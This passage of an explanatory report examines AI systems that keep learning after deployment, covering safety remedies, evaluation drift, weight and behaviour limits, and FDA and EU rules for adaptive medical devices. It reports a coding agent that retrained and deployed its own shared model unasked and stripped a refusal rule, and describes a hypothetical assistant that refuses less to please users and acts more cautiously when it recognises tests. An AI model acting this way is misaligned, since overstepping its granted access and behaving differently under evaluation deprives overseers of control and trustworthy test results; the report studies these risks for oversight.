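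| Remedy | Measure (higher is safer except where marked) | After learning | With the remedy | Original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training | Safe answers, Absolute-Zero 7B | 59.5% | 62.75% | Higher than 62.75% |
| Instruction about memories | Malicious requests refused, SE-Agent | 54.4% | 66.9% | 99.4% |
| Instruction about memories | Harmful choices (lower is safer) | 71.8% | 51.4% | 0% |
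| Instruction in the workflow | Malicious requests refused, AFlow | 5.6% | 13.1% | 36.3% |
| Instruction to check projects | Malicious projects refused, Qwen3-235B | 7.3% | 69.0% | No comparison |

The extra safety training helped least and took the most computation, and it has to be repeated after every round of learning. A second training phase would be hard to fit in on a phone that already uses half its battery on one fine-tuning run. Safety training worked much better in the federated experiments with malicious clients, where it more than undid the damage, but that model had been through safety training before the attack and so had earlier safety behavior to recover.

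The written instructions improved the rejection of malicious projects and required little more than a longer prompt, but they may also make the model reject harmless projects. The test could not detect this because all 371 projects contained malicious code. A model that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent, even though it would be useless for the job.

### A coding agent that retrained its own model

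The agents in these experiments changed because researchers had set them up to learn. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), the AI security lab Irregular described an agent that trained a model without being asked. One copy of a Qwen model, whose weights are publicly available, translated plain-language requests into a query language. Another copy worked as a coding agent that maintained the translation application.

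Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. Its instructions had not mentioned training, weights or deployment. The coding agent then ran on the new weights too, so it had changed its own model as well as the application's.

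To test what else such an update could carry, Irregular then planted six invented pieces of information in the training data, including an API key, an email address and a home address. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the new model could reproduce those three without access to the original data, but not the other three. Deleting the source file later would therefore not remove those three from the model.

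In another test, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors. It then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions, and the model stopped refusing them after the agent updated it. This is less surprising than the first result, because the complaint was about refusals and a rule about competitors is a business policy, not a safeguard against harm. But the change affected every service that used the shared model, including any whose owner wanted to keep the rule.

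The setting made all this unusually easy. Irregular had invented the query language, so the model initially scored zero, leaving a large gap for changes to the surrounding software to close. The agent also had the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result, which few companies would give a program assigned to fix a bug. Irregular found that agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the tools and weights, and less often when the application had an obvious fix. Even capable models completed the whole update less reliably than they proposed it.

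The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. It does show that permission to train and permission to deploy, each reasonable alone, are risky together. Irregular recommends deciding separately whether an agent may change a model and who approves the result. The simplest precaution is to let a maintenance agent read the production weights but not replace them.

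### When a safety test goes out of date

An evaluator's report covers one version of a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that the report gradually becomes outdated if the model keeps learning after release. Its post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months.

CodeBot talks to security researchers, for instance, and becomes better at exploiting software flaws than it was when evaluators tested that ability. It also learns that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less often. This drop in refusals is hard to correct if user satisfaction is the outcome signal, because the few users with bad intentions are also pleased when CodeBot gives in, and every concession counts as a success. CodeBot might also learn to recognise safety tests by their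 style and behave more cautiously during them.

No experiments support the argument, and the initiative concedes that the most advanced models do not yet learn continually at scale. The problem is more immediate for phones or robots that each train overnight than for Composer, whose developer can test every version.

The initiative treats memory as the easier case because an operator can delete a harmful document, but somebody has to find the document first. SE-Agent's weights never changed, yet a report that it refused 99.4 per cent of malicious requests would have been badly wrong about the agent with three rounds of notes. Evaluators have to test the model together with its memory, which differs in every copy after a year of use. Such a memory is difficult to reproduce in a test, and reading it may not reveal how it will affect the model's behaviour.

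Learning after release also gives the developer less control over the training examples. Before release, engineers can leave out dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons. Afterwards, the agent learns from whatever it encounters, which may include that material.

A bad lesson can then spread between copies of an agent. Suppose one of the 300 delivery robots finds that cutting across a cycle path earns better ratings for speed. If the company uses federated training, averaging reduces that robot's weight change to one 300th. This makes it hard for the fleet to learn from one robot's rare experience, but it also gives some protection against one robot's bad lesson. A shared memory doesn't dilute the lesson in this way, so all 300 robots can read its note about the shortcut the next morning.

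Learning after deployment also has advantages. Written memories give developers another way to notice problems, since an engineer can read a note that says "cycle path is faster". They could also help an agent report more accurately what it did last week, and continual learning could let developers correct a fault before the next release.

### Limits on drift

The initiative proposes four responses: limiting how far a model may move from the tested version, logging what it learns, separating its stable parts from those that change, and continuing certification after release. It acknowledges that none of these is fully developed.

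The easiest drift to measure is the distance between the old weights and the new ones:

distance = √(sum over weights of (new value − old value)²)

A small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because some weights matter far more than others. Suppose a model's score for a harmful request is −2, so that it answers 12 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. Now compare two updates:

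- One weight moves by 0.05. For harmful requests, the activation it multiplies is 50, so the score rises by 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, to 0.5, and the model answers 62 per cent of the time. The distance is 0.05.
- Another 10,000 weights each move by 0.01. For harmful requests, the activations they multiply are all 0, so nothing changes. The distance is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1.

A limit of 0.5 would approve the first update and block the second.

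Real models can be just as sensitive to small weight changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes work at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised its score on a set of 500 maths problems from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The 0.016 per cent figure doesn't show how much each weight changed, and the work didn't test refusals. But the result shows that a model that keeps 99.98 per cent of its weights won't necessarily behave much as it did before.

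A limit on changes in behaviour is more useful. The developer keeps a fixed set of questions and compares the new model's answers with those of the tested version, for example by KL divergence. But an average over ordinary questions can hide a serious loss. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the refusal rate for those requests falls from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, only 0.045 per cent of all answers change. That is far below a general limit of 1 per cent, so refusals need their own questions and a much stricter limit.

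### Logs, protected parts and repeated tests

An update log helps people find out what went wrong and restore an earlier state. In the customer-service simulation, the logs revealed the refund that led to the collapse. Shao and colleagues recommend a record that nobody can alter, saved versions with the known safe ones marked, and a tested rollback procedure.

A log of changes to an agent's memory takes little storage, because the entries are short pieces of text. Weights take more. An adapter with 10 million weights occupies 20 MB, so a phone that saved one every night would need 7.3 GB for a year, while saving a whole 3-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight would take about 550 GB. A log of weight changes is also much less informative than a log of notes. Engineers could use it to find which night the behaviour changed, but they would need the training examples to understand why, and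 keeping those examples for a year conflicts with the privacy that on-device training is meant to provide.

Separating stable and changing parts would let an agent learn new skills in an adapter while the weights behind its refusals stay frozen, but freezing those weights is not enough to preserve the refusals. In the two-weight example, the model stopped refusing even though r never changed, and AFlow lost most of its refusals with every weight frozen. The initiative also suggests looking inside the model to check that the mechanism behind its refusals has survived, which could be faster than asking it thousands of questions. It notes that mature tools for this don't exist. Checking only r would also have missed the failure in the two-weight model.

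The remaining option is to test the whole system repeatedly, with its current weights, memory, tools and workflow. The initiative warns that an agent might learn from the tests and become good at passing them. Developers can largely avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, but the copy may still behave differently if it recognises a test from something it learned elsewhere.

The tests also have to be large and frequent enough to catch faults. In their simulation, Shao and colleagues asked 10 test questions every 10 rounds, enough to reveal a collapse. Rarer faults need larger tests, as with the school buses. If an agent gave unsafe answers to 1 per cent of such questions, a test would need 299 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. A server can run that many before every release, but a phone would have to run them overnight, after training and on the same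 battery, and keep using the previous day's weights until the new ones had passed.

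## Rules for devices that keep learning: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Waymo could install its school-bus correction before filing the recall, but the maker of a medical device often needs approval before patients use a changed model. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a company changes a device already on the market. Because a new submission for every retraining cycle would be slow and expensive, US and EU law both let a manufacturer describe future changes in its first application and make them later without applying again.

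Regulators call a model locked if it stays fixed in use, and adaptive if it changes as it runs. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, describes the devices now on sale as "generally locked".

### What US law allows

High-risk devices need premarket approval from the FDA. Many others get a simpler clearance, called a 510(k), by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with no predicate.

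In December 2022 Congress added predetermined change control plans to the law. Under section 360e-4 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, a company doesn't need a new submission for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes. A device with a 510(k) must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

Under the law, a new device also has to be compared with the version of its predicate that the FDA reviewed, not one since changed under the plan. A changed version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Otherwise, a slightly worse version could become the standard for the next device, and the standard could fall further with each one.

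### The three parts of a plan

The FDA described what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). It reissued the guidance in August 2025, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* confirms that the current edition has the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
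- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The manufacturer's plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.

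The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 95 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the company has to show that the new model detects at least 93 per cent. If the new model detects 190 out of 200 emergencies, it also scores 95 per cent, but the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The true figure could therefore be as low as 92 per cent, so the update fails. If the model detects 950 out of 1,000, the margin of error falls to about 1.4 points and the update passes. This example treats the original's 95 per cent as exact, which a real analysis would not. Whether an update passes depends on the amount of test data as well as the limit.

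The company must keep the test data away from the engineers who train the model. It must also compare each new version with both the original device and the current version, to guard against gradual decline. If an update fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and must not implement the update.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. A device changed in breach of its plan would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

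### Automatic changes, local changes and changes outside the plan

A plan must state whether people approve each update or software installs it automatically. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, which it also calls continuous learning, but says they add complexity. It suggests that manufacturers limit what these updates can change and discuss the updates with the agency before applying.

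The plan must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which differ between hospitals or patients. The company must explain which differences justify the local changes. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

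The device must keep its intended use. In the intensive-care example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. The company needs a new submission to advertise this, because the plan covered only detection and had no method for testing predictions. The FDA would also require a new submission if software for doctors' use started advising patients directly, or if a skin-lesion tool switched to thermal cameras that its plan didn't mention.

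Even a planned change can fall outside the plan if the company changes the method. In a second version of the ventilator example, the company can't use the reference standard (the agreed way of determining each patient's true condition) it had promised, so it uses a different one and needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission too.

### Fibresolve's retrained model

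Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, along with a plan for updating its locked model. The plan uses older names for the list of permitted changes and the method for making them. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under this plan.

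The company could retrain the model and release it without a new submission if the new version met two conditions. Its overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly identifies) had to meet the same statistical targets as the original device. It also had to perform no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients, within the limits of the test. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

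The second condition can catch a retrained model that meets the first but is clearly worse than the current version. If the target for sensitivity was 80 per cent and the current version reached 90, a retrained model at 82 per cent would meet the target but probably fail the comparison. Testing subgroups also catches losses that an average would hide.

Fibresolve's plan permits retraining the model centrally and then testing it, but the model doesn't learn while doctors use it. Composer's releases follow a similar process, but Fibresolve's acceptance rules are agreed with a regulator beforehand.

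### How many devices have plans

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for 43 (5.4 per cent) of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that they called this a possible "missed opportunity" and could not identify what was holding companies back.

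Other counts of devices with predetermined change control plans differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent) in 2024 alone. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, and for nine of them the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary.

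Plans seem to be becoming more common. Of those 34 devices, 22 received clearance in 2025. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) counted plans for three of the 27 AI devices newly authorised that month, including software that looks for a heart disease in electrocardiograms.

None of these figures shows how many devices learn in use. If marketed devices are generally locked, as *AEGIS* reports, the number is probably very small, and most plans are for retraining by the manufacturer.

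### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU addresses the same question in the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI in many fields. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The manufacturer has to show through a conformity assessment that the device meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Retraining a model or changing its weights is therefore not automatically a substantial modification.

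Article 43(4) also has an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial if the manufacturer determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Because this includes changes to performance, describing the training method isn't enough, and the manufacturer also has to determine in advance how well the changed system will work.

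The exception resembles a US plan but is far less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't say how precisely a manufacturer must define the permitted changes. The Act's concept of "substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, which has its own procedures for changes. A change permitted under the AI Act could therefore still need approval under the device rules.

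The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

### A heart monitor that adjusts its own alarm

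Suppose a hospital monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate goes above 120 beats a minute. It uses a neural network to tell heartbeats from the noise of a patient moving. Because some people's hearts normally beat faster than others', the monitor adjusts the threshold every night:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.1 × (resting rate + 50 − old threshold)

A limit keeps the result between 110 and 130. For a patient with a resting rate of 90, the threshold moves to 122 after the first night, reaches 130 on the seventh and stays there.

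The table gives the likely answer for several changes to this monitor. Neither regulator has ruled on such a device.

| Change | US plan | EU exception |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust each patient's threshold between 110 and 130 | Possible, as an automatic local change with fixed limits | Possible, if the first assessment covers the rule, the limits and the performance |
| Retrain the network centrally and send the same version to every monitor | Possible, if each version passes the agreed tests | Possible, on the same condition |
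| Retrain the network separately on each monitor | Difficult, because each monitor would have to test its own version | Difficult, because the performance of each version is hard to predict |
| Let the threshold rise without limit if staff keep silencing alarms | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Predict heart attacks an hour ahead | New submission | New assessment, because the purpose is new |

The first change is the easiest to foresee. If the monitor uses whole numbers, there are only 21 possible thresholds, and the company can test them all before the first patient uses the monitor. If the original authorisation covers the whole range, moving the threshold within that range might not count as a modification.

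The network, by contrast, has far too many possible settings to test in advance, even if only an adapter with 10 million weights changes, so approval has to depend on testing each new version. The company can run those tests when it retrains the network centrally, but a monitor that retrained itself overnight would have to store the test data and acceptance rules itself.

### When the monitor's alarms distort its data

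Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers systems that keep learning and whose outputs may affect their future inputs. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence those inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

A heart monitor could easily create a feedback loop. Suppose it sounds 100 alarms in a month, and 20 are for patients whose condition is becoming dangerous. Nurses treat 15 of these patients in time to prevent an emergency, and the other five have one. If the monitor learned from recorded emergencies, it would count 95 alarms as false when only 80 were. It might then raise its alarm threshold and fail to give early warning for some patients like the 15 who were treated in time.

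The fixed rule avoids this loop because it uses the resting heart rate and ignores what happened after each alarm. But it can still create a milder loop if a drug given after an alarm slows the patient's heart, which lowers the threshold and causes more alarms.

A company could reduce these risks by having doctors review a sample of alarms without relying on whether an emergency followed. It could also stop adjusting the threshold while a patient's treatment is changing. The FDA's rules for data require a plan to justify the reference standard and explain how the company will limit bias. A record of emergencies would be a poor reference standard because alarms can prevent the emergencies they predict.

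### Many monitors with different weights

Neither regime requires a separate approval for every copy of a device. The FDA would review one plan covering the local changes and the differences between patients or hospitals that justify them. It recommends that the labelling describe the version a user has, including any site-specific changes. It also asks how the company will track harmful incidents for each update and whether the company can restore an earlier version.

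The AI Act applies its exception to the system as a whole and has no special procedure for thousands of copies with different weights. A manufacturer would have to convince the assessor that every permitted copy would comply. This is feasible for 21 thresholds. The Act doesn't specify how much detail to provide, which becomes a serious problem for separately trained networks.

Testing each copy of a device on its own patient provides too little data to show that the copy is safe. Suppose a monitor detects all five of a patient's emergencies. This is weak evidence of safety, because a monitor that detects only 55 per cent of emergencies would still detect all five about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The patient would also be at risk during the five emergencies needed to collect this evidence.

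A company can instead run the learning procedure on recordings from, say, 1,000 earlier patients and test each version it produces on later recordings from the same patient. That would show how often the procedure produces a bad version and for which patients. But it wouldn't show that the version beside a particular bed is safe, especially if the patient has a condition that was rare in the recordings. The monitor would also need a fixed upper limit, such as an alarm that sounds at 130 whatever the network calculates.

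### Plans that are too narrow or too open

One criticism is that the plans allow too little learning. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, which excludes any change nobody anticipated. The intensive-care model's ability to predict instability might save lives, but patients would have to wait for a new review to benefit from it. There are also few plans, which suggests that many companies find them unhelpful or not worth the work.

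The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the FDA granted the first of the 43 plans only in the third quarter of 2023 and finalised its guidance at the end of 2024. The extra review also has a purpose, because a warning an hour ahead could lead doctors to give a strong drug to a patient who still looks well. The company should have to show that the predictions are right often enough to justify that.

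The opposite criticism is that regulators may approve a procedure without knowing what it will produce. When they approve central retraining, nobody has seen the future weights. The FDA addresses this by requiring every new version to pass an acceptance test before release. This is a good safeguard against errors the test measures, but a less convincing one against rare errors, or against a language model that starts giving bad advice on a subject the test doesn't cover.

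*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes a related gap in the FDA's guidance. Companies may use a language model to judge other models' answers and choose which update to release, but the guidance sets no standard for how accurate that judge must be. The paper proposes that companies also document an independent clinical evaluation, though it concedes that the benefits of its proposals are untested. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor but doesn't settle what evidence is needed for an update that the supervisor chooses.

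Both criticisms would be easier to judge if companies published what happened after release. The radiology review found that public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and set no level of drift that would trigger retraining. The plans themselves may include these, since companies can keep confidential details out of the summaries. The FDA's database of harmful incidents can't fill the gap either, because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in accuracy isn't a reportable event. If the heart monitor began to miss one more emergency in every hundred, each hospital might see only one extra missed case, which would look like bad luck.
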